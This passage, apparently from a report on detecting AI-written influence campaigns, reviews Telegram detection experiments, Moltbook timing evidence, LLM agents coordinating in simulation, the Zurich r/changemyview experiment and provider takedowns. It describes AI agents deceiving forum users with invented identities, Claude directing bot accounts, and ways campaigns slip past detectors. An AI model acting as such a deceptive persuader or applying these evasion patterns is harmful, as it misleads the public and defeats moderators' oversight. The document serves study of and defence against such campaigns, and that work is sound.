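Fan groups probably cause the same trouble. Fans follow the same few accounts and react to the same announcements, and some agree on a time to post so that a hashtag will trend. Hristakieva and colleagues name fandoms as an example of harmless coordination but didn't study one. Vargas and colleagues suggest that the academics in their data can stand in for fans of a sports team. The academics coordinated less than the politicians, but that is weak evidence about fans who organise.

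Some groups contain both paid accounts and genuine activists. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites research on "sincere activists" who unknowingly help to spread a state's messages. These activists may repost much the same material as the paid accounts, so a method based on reposts can easily group the two together.

These errors could most hurt people who depend on social media to be heard. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) warns of harm to protesters and minority communities, and notes that someone could frame an innocent account by building a network of fake ones around it. It recommends that people review the results and correct mistakes. In the parking thread, a reviewer could check whether the five accounts have posted in the forum about anything besides parking, or whether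 a residents' group had openly asked its members to comment.

### Testing on campaigns that platforms had already caught

An incomplete list of takedowns can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose there are 100 campaigns of equal size. Half of them copy messages carelessly, and a detector finds 80% of their accounts. The other half are careful, and it finds 10% of theirs. The platform has caught 45 of the careless campaigns and five of the careful ones. Researchers who test the detector on those 50 will report that it finds 73% of campaign accounts, when it finds 45% across all 100.

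Schoch and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter might have used techniques like theirs to catch the campaigns in its archive, but they give some reasons to doubt it. Twitter mentioned tips from law enforcement and other companies, and it could see network addresses. It also released the Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, although accounts in different batches had posted the same messages at the same time. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019) had already concluded that Twitter did not seem to look for this kind of copying.

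They are probably right about Twitter's methods, but that doesn't remove the bias. Workers who copy messages may be careless in other ways, such as running many accounts from one internet connection. A platform that looked only at network addresses would then still mostly catch campaigns that copy. The Korean accounts are better evidence because their names came from laptops, but they represent only one campaign from 2012.

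Researchers still depend on takedowns to identify the accounts in a campaign. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) did so for state-backed campaigns from several countries in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. They had no takedown list for the 2019 British election, so they counted accounts as coordinated if a similarity method had linked them. They acknowledge that this can't show whether the accounts were inauthentic. The takedowns that Schoch and colleagues tested end in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when most workers who needed several different messages still had to write each one themselves.

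## Detecting coordination when language models write every message

Schoch and colleagues thought the traces of astroturfing would be hard to hide because few sponsors have the resources to make every account distinctive. Language models make this possible with far fewer resources. Miriam Milzner, a researcher quoted by the Weizenbaum Institute, argues that the effort an operator puts into disguise reveals how much they stand to lose if caught. That inference gets much weaker when an ordinary company can disguise its accounts as well as a secret service can, so investigators may learn less from the disguise about who is behind a campaign.

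Antonakaki and Ioannidis test most directly which traces remain. They inserted channels into real Telegram data that contained up to 195 genuine channels at a time, so they knew exactly which ones they had added.

### Campaigns planted among real channels

A Telegram channel broadcasts posts to subscribers, so the researchers looked for coordinated channels instead of coordinated accounts. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write posts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each channel used the description and style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day, plus either one or four posts promoting the campaign's story, which the researchers call its narrative. Some stories were about invented organisations with distinctive names, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor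 would soon open.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested 20 combinations of wording, timing, links and period, and generated each one three times. Within a campaign, the channels either posted the same text, reworded it, wrote half their versions in Russian, or retold the story in the styles they imitated. They posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Each campaign fell in either a calm fortnight or the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel.

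They then ran five detectors, each of which looked for a different kind of match between two channels:

- Identical text: both posted the same text within an hour.
- Shared link: both posted the same web address within an hour.
- Timing: both posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- Similar wording: both used many of the same words and phrases within six hours, with rare ones counting for more.
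- Similar meaning: both made much the same point within six hours. A neural network turns each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so an English post can match its Russian translation.

The detectors adjust for how much each channel publishes. If two channels have *c* pairs of matching messages, and published *n*₁ and *n*₂ original posts, the weight of the link between them is

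*w* = *c* / √(*n*₁*n*₂).

A channel's score is the sum of its five largest weights. In early tests without the division, large news channels outranked the campaign because they covered the same events and so published many similar posts.

### Frequent and infrequent campaign posts

The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC for selected campaigns. Unless the first column lists a different value, each campaign had ten channels, no links and four narrative posts per channel per day.

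| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Russian and English, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
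| Reworded, over six hours, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Vague rumour, reworded, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague rumour in borrowed voices, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors worked well on campaigns that left the trace they measured, and were no better than guessing on the others. The text detector sometimes did worse than guessing, probably because some genuine channels publish identical text. If 18% of genuine channels did and no campaign channel did, the ROC-AUC would be 0.41, because the remaining 82% would tie with the campaign channels and a tie counts as half.

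Rewording only partly defeated the similar-wording detector, because distinctive names tend to survive a rewrite. The detector did much worse on small campaigns and on most of the vague rumours. Its better results on campaigns in borrowed voices may be partly because the rewriting failed for 3–6% of the narrative posts in those campaigns, and the channel posted the original text.

The detector of similar meaning found every campaign that published four narrative posts a day, even in two languages or during the war. At one post a day, its ROC-AUC was still respectable, but few of the channels it ranked highest belonged to a campaign. Precision among the ten highest-scoring channels was 0.10 for the reworded rumour and 0.03 for the one in borrowed voices, where the top-ten lists from all three versions of the campaign contained one campaign channel in total.

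The formula explains most of this drop. In an idealised campaign, every narrative post matches exactly one post in each of the other channels, and ordinary posts never match anything. With four narrative posts a day, each channel publishes 14 posts, so each link has a weight of 4/14, or about 0.29, and the five largest add up to a score of 1.43. With one narrative post a day, the weight is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the score is 0.45.

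In the first week of July, the median score among comparable genuine channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A campaign channel that scored 1.43 would stand out. One that scored 0.45 would be roughly level with the top tenth of the 195 genuine channels, so about 19 of them could rank above it on a list with only ten places. Outscoring 90% of genuine channels corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.90, which is close to the measured 0.94 and 0.87.

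The calculation simplifies how posts match. In practice, some retellings differ too much to count as matches, and two ordinary posts about the same headline may match by accident. The calculation still shows why a high ROC-AUC was little help here. The campaign channels ranked above most of the genuine ones, but a moderator reads from the top of the list, where the most repetitive genuine channels are.

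Fictional stories seem to make the test too easy for the detector of similar meaning, because its success depends on how many genuine participants make the same point, and no real channel had a reason to mention an invented relief group. Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that the stories don't weaken the test, since the detectors measure how channels behave and not whether a claim is true, but real campaigns usually promote a view that some people already hold. In the parking thread, fifteen residents support the charge, probably for many of the same reasons as the operator's five accounts. If two accounts have posted one reply each and the replies agree, the weight of their link is 1/√(1 × 1), or 1, whether one person or two wrote the replies.

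The planted channels were also new, with only two weeks of posts, unlike the older accounts that many real operators use.

### Which genuine channels the detectors flag

The researchers also set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels and counted the genuine channels it flagged. For campaigns with four narrative posts a day, the detector of similar meaning flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels. For the rumour in borrowed voices at one post a day, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195. With ten campaign channels among roughly 205, only about 20% of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign. If campaigns ran 0.5% of a platform's channels, that share would be about 2% at the same error rates.

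These errors fell unevenly across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of channels collecting open-source intelligence reports, and 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to how repetitive each group's output is. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government resemble each other even when they aren't coordinating.

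The affected groups change with the detector and the campaign. During the war, the detector that looks for similar wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 56% of the channels that collect intelligence reports, compared with 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. A platform therefore can't measure a detector's political bias once and correct for it everywhere. These percentages are rough, because the data included only eight Israeli channels and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves. Israeli channels were few because the data covered English and Russian, while large Israeli outlets mostly publish in Hebrew.

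Some of these flags may be correct, because the dataset includes state media outlets and channels that relay their content, and nobody knows which of these were coordinating in 2025.

### When the other participants are also machine-written

For their second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which the same language model wrote the posts of 100 real channels. They replayed real messages from another 20 official and state-media channels so that news of real events would reach the simulated ones. The simulation tracked the daily rise and fall of attention to the conflict better than a statistical model did (a correlation of 0.86 versus 0.64), but it reacted too weakly to the outbreak of war. Simulated posts about the conflict roughly doubled on the first day, while real posts rose more than tenfold. A simple classifier could also tell simulated posts from real ones with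 a ROC-AUC of 0.96.

None of the five detectors could find a campaign in this setting. The detector based on similar meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, and to catch 80% of the campaign channels it had to flag more than half of the others. The median score for ordinary channels was 6.1, about 40 times the real figure of 0.14. Scores can exceed 5 because one post may match several posts in another channel.

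The simulated campaign channels were also busier than the planted ones, averaging 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, alongside the same four narrative posts. The idealised calculation then gives a score of 5 × 4/49.5, or 0.40, which is below the level that a tenth of real channels exceeded. The campaign might therefore have been hard to find even among real channels. The researchers acknowledge that two things changed at once but think the similarity of the simulated channels had much the larger effect. They are probably right, since even a score of 1.43 would look ordinary next to a median of 6.1.

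Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real discussion could move in the same direction as more people write with language models. Their simulation is an extreme case because a single model wrote for every channel and all the channels reacted to the same 20 sources. People use different models and mostly bring their own opinions, so their posts should vary more than the simulated ones, but nobody has measured how much of that variety remains when language models write the posts.

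The simulation also included campaigns that persuaded ordinary channels. In some runs, each campaign channel had five ordinary channels among its followers. When the campaign reworded its story, 15 ordinary channels in each of these runs began to retell it in their own posts, usually after following a campaign channel. No channel did so in runs without followers. The similar-meaning detector then flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels (73%) as campaign members, compared with about 51% of the other channels outside the campaign. False accusations were therefore already common, and persuasion made them somewhat more likely. The comparison is rough because the other channels include the 20 replayed ones, which couldn't be persuaded.

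The same thing could easily happen in a forum. A resident who reads the operator's replies, finds them convincing and repeats the argument in another thread would look like the operator's sixth account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, how its connections develop, and who influenced whom. The moderator might be able to clear the resident by checking who made the argument first, but only if the moderator had noticed the original five accounts.

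### Adding up signs of machine writing

Detectors of coordination usually ignore whether a machine wrote the posts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines evidence of coordination with evidence of machine authorship. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real social media streams and compared several text detectors. The best was RoBERTa, the same network that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on Reddit and Telegram messages. The method then adds up the detector's results by user, period and topic to find where machine-written messages cluster. In the planted scenarios, it recovered clear patterns from small campaigns.

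Counting flags across many posts can reveal a campaign even when the detector is unreliable. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 ordinary posts an hour and a detector flags 2% of them. That averages 20 flags an hour, and random variation will usually keep the count between 11 and 29. If a campaign adds 50 posts and the detector catches 60% of them, there will be about 30 extra flags, far more than chance would explain. *Lost in Transformation* (2023) similarly concluded that classifiers of limited reliability could still reveal a campaign, provided that it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

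The parking operator posts only five replies, which would add three flags to that hour, too few for anyone to notice. Grouping replies by topic would make the campaign easier to detect. A thread with 20 ordinary replies would get three or more flags only 0.7% of the time, whereas the parking thread would average 3.3 flags. But a forum with 1,000 ordinary threads of that size would also produce about seven false alarms, and catching 60% of short replies is optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. In a thread for non-native speakers, or one on a subject people tend to discuss formally, the detector might wrongly flag several members.

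Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of machine-written content and of coordinated activity across users, periods and topics. These results are harder to interpret than those from the planted scenarios, because nobody knows which campaigns were really there. Genuine supporters were also starting to use chatbots in 2024. They would have posted most about the biggest news, so their machine-written posts would have clustered by time and topic too. An investigator can use the method to find an unusual burst of machine-written posts, but would need other evidence, such as shared technical records or a payment, to show that someone organised it.

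### Coordination without a central plan

A campaign run by language-model agents may not need anyone to coordinate it. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Forty were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The other ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag.

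The researchers ran three versions, which differed only in what the ten campaign agents knew. In the first, they shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also met in a private channel every five steps to propose tactics, and another agent combined the proposals into a strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Also discussed tactics | Ordinary agents |
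|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reshares that went to campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | not given |

The agents behaved alike even when they didn't know who their teammates were, and giving them a list of their teammates' names had nearly as much effect as holding regular meetings. Keller and colleagues expected groups of accounts in an ordinary astroturfing campaign to start and stop together as instructions arrived. An investigator might find no such instructions in a campaign like this one, because the agents wouldn't need any after the first prompt.

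The agents shared a model and a goal, and they tended to repeat whatever had already attracted attention, even though copying didn't save them effort as it does for paid workers. In one recorded explanation, an agent described "repeating a similar message that has already gained some engagement". Such explanations may not reflect what produced a post, but the agents' behaviour matched this one.

Part of the gap between campaign and ordinary agents must come from the set-up. All ten campaign agents were promoting one candidate with one hashtag, while the figure for ordinary agents mixes supporters with opponents. Ten sincere supporters might also have sounded alike, and the comparison doesn't measure how much. Orlando and colleagues didn't test a detector. One based on similar meaning would probably have found these agents easily, but unlike Antonakaki and Ioannidis's agents, they had not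 been told to vary their messages.

The study provides little evidence about timing, which was one of the strongest traces of the older campaigns, because the simulation moved in steps and a random number determined which actions an agent took. The study used only one model and ran each version three times, so the small differences between versions are much less certain than the large gap between campaign and ordinary agents.

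### Timing on Moltbook

Language models wrote much of the text on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses timing as its main evidence for who was behind that text. It covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks, in January and February 2026.

Many Moltbook agents run on software that wakes them every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make the intervals less regular. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, which gives 0 for perfectly regular timing and about 1 for completely random timing. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored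 above 1 as influenced by people.

The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71 and looks ambiguous even if no person intervenes. It must post more than three quarters of the time to score below 0.5. Interruptions also distort the score. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study, and including that gap would raise the score of an agent with a perfect four-hour schedule to slightly above 1.

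Li uses the shutdown to check the classification. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming without their owners' help. These two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less than it first appears to.

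The evidence about four prolific accounts is stronger. Together they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in that part of the analysis (32.4%), and they posted nearly all of these on 5 February. Comparing their comments for similarity would not have exposed them. Comments by the same account in this group had an average similarity score of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a typical account (higher scores mean more alike). Comments by different accounts in the group averaged 0.160.

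The four accounts' timing was much less varied. On 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts usually commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If two unrelated programs each waited an exponentially distributed time averaging 12 minutes, only about 8% of their gaps would be under a minute. Two unrelated programs working through the same list of new posts could still comment at nearly the same time by accident, so the gaps are excellent evidence of automation and good but incomplete evidence of common control.

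Li first concludes that one person ran all four accounts, then says that the varied texts suggest either several operators or one who deliberately varied the content. The texts can't show which is right. Comments from different accounts were about as similar as comments from the same account, which is expected if one program wrote everything but could also happen if four separate programs each produced varied output. Another 174,282 comments on the site had no author listed, so an analysis of who commented together would miss any other accounts that posted them.

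The four accounts were easy to notice because they produced almost a third of the comments while making up only 0.02% of the accounts. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to the site's intervention. An operator who posted less and spread the comments over several hours would have avoided both the high volume and the close timing that gave these accounts away. In the Telegram experiment, the timing detector did no better than chance on such campaigns.

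## Language-model agents in live communities

Moltbook's agents mostly address other agents, whereas in the University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, people argued with machines without knowing it. The Zurich accounts were nearly language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a discussion, decide what to do and post, with little or no human direction. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, so the accounts were not fully independent.

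### How the Zurich accounts worked

On r/changemyview, an author who reconsiders or modifies the opinion in their post can award a "delta" (∆), a public acknowledgement, to the comment responsible. The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary they wrote while the experiment was still running, they describe how the system produced each comment:

1. A language model with web search discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
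2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping topics and readability balanced.
3. In one condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies.
5. A model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

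In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the guesses about the author. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

The table shows how often comments earned a delta and the share of regular commenters with a lower success rate. Regular commenters had made at least 30 comments in the previous year, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

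| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular commenters outperformed | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% | | |

Personal information made little visible difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the true effect of personalisation could be anything from 7 percentage points worse to 9 points better. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) summarises an earlier controlled trial by Salvi and others, in which a model given personal information changed more minds than human opponents did, but its advantage shrank without that information. The Zurich results neither confirm nor rule out such an effect.

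### What the success rates mean

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that someone later deleted. Excluding these posts could bias the result in either direction. Authors who stay to discuss their views may be less likely to delete their posts and more likely to award deltas, while authors who lose an argument badly may delete theirs.

The 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, again assuming equal groups. In the worst case, none of the deleted posts would have produced one, and the success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the gap.

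The comparison with people is a bigger problem because the researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions, not between AI and human commenters. Members choose which posts to answer, and many of their comments are presumably quick remarks, whereas each AI comment was selected as the best of 16 candidates. The researchers adjusted for how soon a comment appeared, and they favoured the human side by counting a delta awarded anywhere in the replies below a comment. The comparison with experts also helps because they were evidently good at persuasion, but they were not asked to write their best reply to a randomly chosen post.

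A high success rate per comment also doesn't show that more post authors changed their minds. Suppose a post attracts 40 direct replies and its author awards one delta. The average success rate is 2.5%, close to the human figure. An AI comment that arrives early and covers most of the good arguments might win a delta that the author would otherwise have given to a person who made the same point an hour later. The researchers could have tested for this by randomly choosing some posts to leave alone and comparing how many deltas authors awarded on those posts and on the others. They didn't report such a comparison.

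Deltas vary in meaning, too. In one discussion the researchers reproduce, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects. The poster gave one delta for a comment that raised factors they had previously ignored, and another after agreeing that all teachers should earn enough to keep jobs competitive. The poster didn't say in either reply that they had dropped the original idea. Awarding a delta is also polite in a forum where people have asked strangers to argue with them, and the researchers didn't report checking later what posters believed.

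The experiment is good evidence that undisclosed AI comments could win recognition on r/changemyview more often than typical human comments. It is much weaker evidence about how many opinions those comments changed, and weaker still about forums where people haven't asked anyone to change their minds.

### Who noticed the accounts

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. But the researchers could know only about suspicions that users voiced where the researchers were looking. A suspicious reader may have said nothing or complained privately to a moderator, and the forum's rules discourage members from accusing each other of bad faith.

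According to press reports, Reddit's systems had restricted 21 of the 34 accounts, so Reddit may have noticed something suspicious. The figure fits the forum moderators' April 2025 announcement, in which they listed 13 accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others. They did not explain what had triggered the removals. Reddit might have found a shared network address, which would be evidence of common control, or mistaken new accounts that posted long comments for spam. It could have acted on either signal without recognising that a language model was involved.

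Published counts of the comments also differ. Press reports gave a total of 1,783, whereas the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed contains 1,532. The other 251 may have been lost to deletions or Reddit's restrictions before anyone compiled the archive, though that is a guess. Missing comments would also explain why they mention 34 accounts in their text but count only 33 in their data, since an account with no surviving comments would not appear in the archive. The researchers' figure of 1,061 is a count of posts, and it dates from before the experiment ended. The archive covers 1,515 discussions, some of them in four other forums.

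Methods that look for groups of accounts would have worked poorly on the Zurich accounts. Kumar and colleagues could pair sockpuppets because two accounts with the same owner typically appeared together in several threads. The Zurich accounts almost never appeared together, unless the missing comments were mostly in discussions where another of the accounts had already posted. The archive has only 17 more comments than discussions, so at least 1,498 discussions contain only one comment from these accounts. The accounts also weren't unusually busy, with an average of 46 surviving comments each over about four months.

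The text of the comments might have exposed the agents. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, which is suspiciously uniform and long enough for a detector to analyze. At the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured on texts from r/changemyview, their classifier would flag about 40 of an agent's 46 comments, compared with fewer than one of an ordinary member's. This estimate is optimistic for the community-aligned comments, because the model that wrote them was trained on human writing from the forum. A moderator would also need a reason to collect each member's comments.

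### What the agents wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the released comments. The model labeled 43% of them as containing a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience like surviving trauma. In one comment, the agent claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. The agent referred to characteristics of the person it was answering, or of a group, in 46% of comments. At least one of these two kinds of identity reference appeared in 67% of comments.

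These claims make the success rates harder to interpret, since some authors may have awarded deltas because they believed false testimony, which an honest human expert can't offer. The archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether invented identities worked better, or whether one model invented them more often than the others.

Invented personal details could also help moderators detect these accounts, because an account may contradict itself. At the average rate, each account would have made about 20 comments with identity claims, which take some care to keep consistent. Jaidka and Ahmed had the model label each comment separately, so they didn't check for contradictions within an account. A contradiction would only be a lead, because people also exaggerate online.

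Some of their other findings are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% of the comments disagreed with the person or corrected them, which they describe as far above the human norm. However, r/changemyview requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the author's view. The human norms also came from earlier studies of the forum, not from people who answered the same posts. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison within the same discussions is still needed.

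Jaidka and Ahmed's conclusions about mental shortcuts are also uneven. They call confirmation bias especially prevalent, but the model found it in 24% of comments, well behind three other biases on their list. Two people agreed with the model's bias labels about 95% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed treat this accuracy as an upper limit because the two people were judging answers the model had already given, on the same examples used to improve its instructions.

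### Campaigns seen from inside an AI company

Moderators can see a campaign only after it starts posting, but the company that provides the model may see the operators preparing it. In an "influence-as-a-service" business that Anthropic uncovered, Claude wrote content and decided when social media bot accounts would comment on, like or re-share posts by real users. A forum's moderators would see this activity, but they couldn't see that a model was directing it.

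Two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, show what else a provider can learn. One was an Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. They gave ChatGPT draft articles in English, asked it to check them against a publication's guidelines, and had it write emails to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts that they used the names of seven invented journalists, several of whom had social media profiles to make them look established. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets.

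OpenAI may have started with more than the chats. One of the invented names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). A provider can use a name from a platform to find the chats behind it, then use those chats to find material elsewhere.

The operation also ran a commenting campaign that resembles the parking operator's. Its accounts posted batches of comments in Persian and English, often only minutes apart. They left more than two dozen series of hostile Persian replies under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. Most comments received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. A platform could find patterns like this close timing and mutual liking without access to anyone's chats.

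Only the operators' chats with ChatGPT showed how they reported their results. They had ChatGPT prepare figures for internal reports, which counted views of the posts they had commented under rather than views of their comments. One comment under a broadcaster's popular post could then appear to have reached everyone who saw the post. According to Iran Journal, OpenAI considered this misleading.

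The second operation, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, came from Russia and targeted Latin America. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). From these reports, OpenAI learned of a supposedly independent research centre that the Russians appeared to control through a fictitious female persona. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they worked for and wrote much of its published research themselves. A text detector would have found little to flag in the work these employees wrote in good faith.

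Operators also reveal how they plan to automate their work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several social media sites. Mina writes that, in a case Anthropic published in September, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator used the results in conversations with people who didn't know AI was involved. The posts were probably public, but only the provider could see someone collecting them for an impersonation.

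The parking operator's request would be at least as revealing, because the operator has to tell the model to write five replies in five voices. A provider could see from that one request that the same person was producing all five. The table compares what different observers can usually see.

| Evidence | Provider of a closed model | Forum's platform | Members and moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and unpublished drafts | yes | no | no |
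| Several personas written for one customer | yes | no | no |
| Network addresses and devices used to post | no | yes | no |
| Who cast each vote | no | yes | no |
| Published posts | only by searching for them | yes | yes |
| How many people viewed a post | no | yes | sometimes |

The provider still cannot be sure of a user's intent from the chats it sees. A novelist, a teacher preparing a debate or a council officer rehearsing for a public meeting might all ask for five residents' opinions on parking charges. Evidence that someone posted the replies from five accounts would remove much of that doubt, but the platform holds that evidence. Combining the provider's and the platform's evidence would be more reliable than using either alone, but companies would have to share more information about private chats.

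Even investigators who can read the chats may not be able to identify the sponsor. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for clients, but it could not name the firm. It linked the Russian case to an organisation that is reportedly the successor to earlier influence operations, but did not make a definitive attribution.

These cases also don't show how often providers succeed. Bot Mutiny gives OpenAI's total as 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or one a month, but nobody knows how many it missed. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), not typical ones. A small case, such as a local parking company using a chatbot for ten minutes, would be unlikely to appear in either company's reports.

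### What providers lose with open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An operator who runs one on their own computers sends no instructions to the developer, so the top two rows of the table become "no" for every observer. The developer also has no customer account to ban. If the operator rents computing power, the hosting company might notice something, but it may have less reason or ability to inspect the text.

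Open-weight models have been good enough for this work for some time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used one to write the campaigns they planted in Telegram data. Llama 3.1 405B, another open-weight model, was one of three models that wrote the Zurich experiment's generic and personalised comments. The researchers didn't report results for each model, so the experiment doesn't show how well Llama would have done alone.

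Using several closed models also limits what each provider can see. The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same pipeline, so neither company would have handled all the text. Operators can also switch to other tools when a provider refuses them. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes efforts linked to Chinese law enforcement that continued with other tools after OpenAI's models refused to help.

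Bans may interrupt a campaign without ending it. Iran Journal reports that all the accounts in the Bogus Bylines case had been shut down by August 2026, yet the most recent article appeared in October. Editors may have delayed publishing the article or republished an old one, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT.

### AI swarms

Some researchers expect agents to take over much more of the work of running persuasion campaigns. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January 2026 policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

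The article draws on existing research into persuasive AI text and earlier influence campaigns. Its authors' main warning, that swarms could fake a public consensus, is a projection from that evidence. Known cases and experiments come close to each condition separately:

| Condition | Closest evidence | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | The invented journalists in the Iranian operation | People managed them |
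| Shared goal with varied text | Orlando and colleagues' campaign agents, and the planted Telegram channels | The agents were in a simulation, and the public never saw the channels |
| Adjusting to reactions | The Zurich agents, which tailored comments to each post | They rarely commented again in the same discussion |
| Little supervision | The operation in which Claude decided when bots would act | A business ran it and used personas with set political motives |
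| Several platforms | The Iranian operation's accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram | People ran the operation |

None of these cases combines all five conditions. Combining them doesn't look especially difficult, since each part already exists, but parts that work separately can fail together. Orlando and colleagues' agents tended to repeat whatever was already popular, which would make a real swarm easier to find. A swarm that adjusted to reactions might also learn to make its posts less similar, but the experiments so far provide little evidence on this.

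The word "swarm" can also make a campaign sound larger than it needs to be. The parking operator's five accounts would meet the definition if agents ran them, remembered earlier threads and could follow the argument to other sites. Five accounts would be enough to influence a thread with 20 replies.

### How much campaigns achieve

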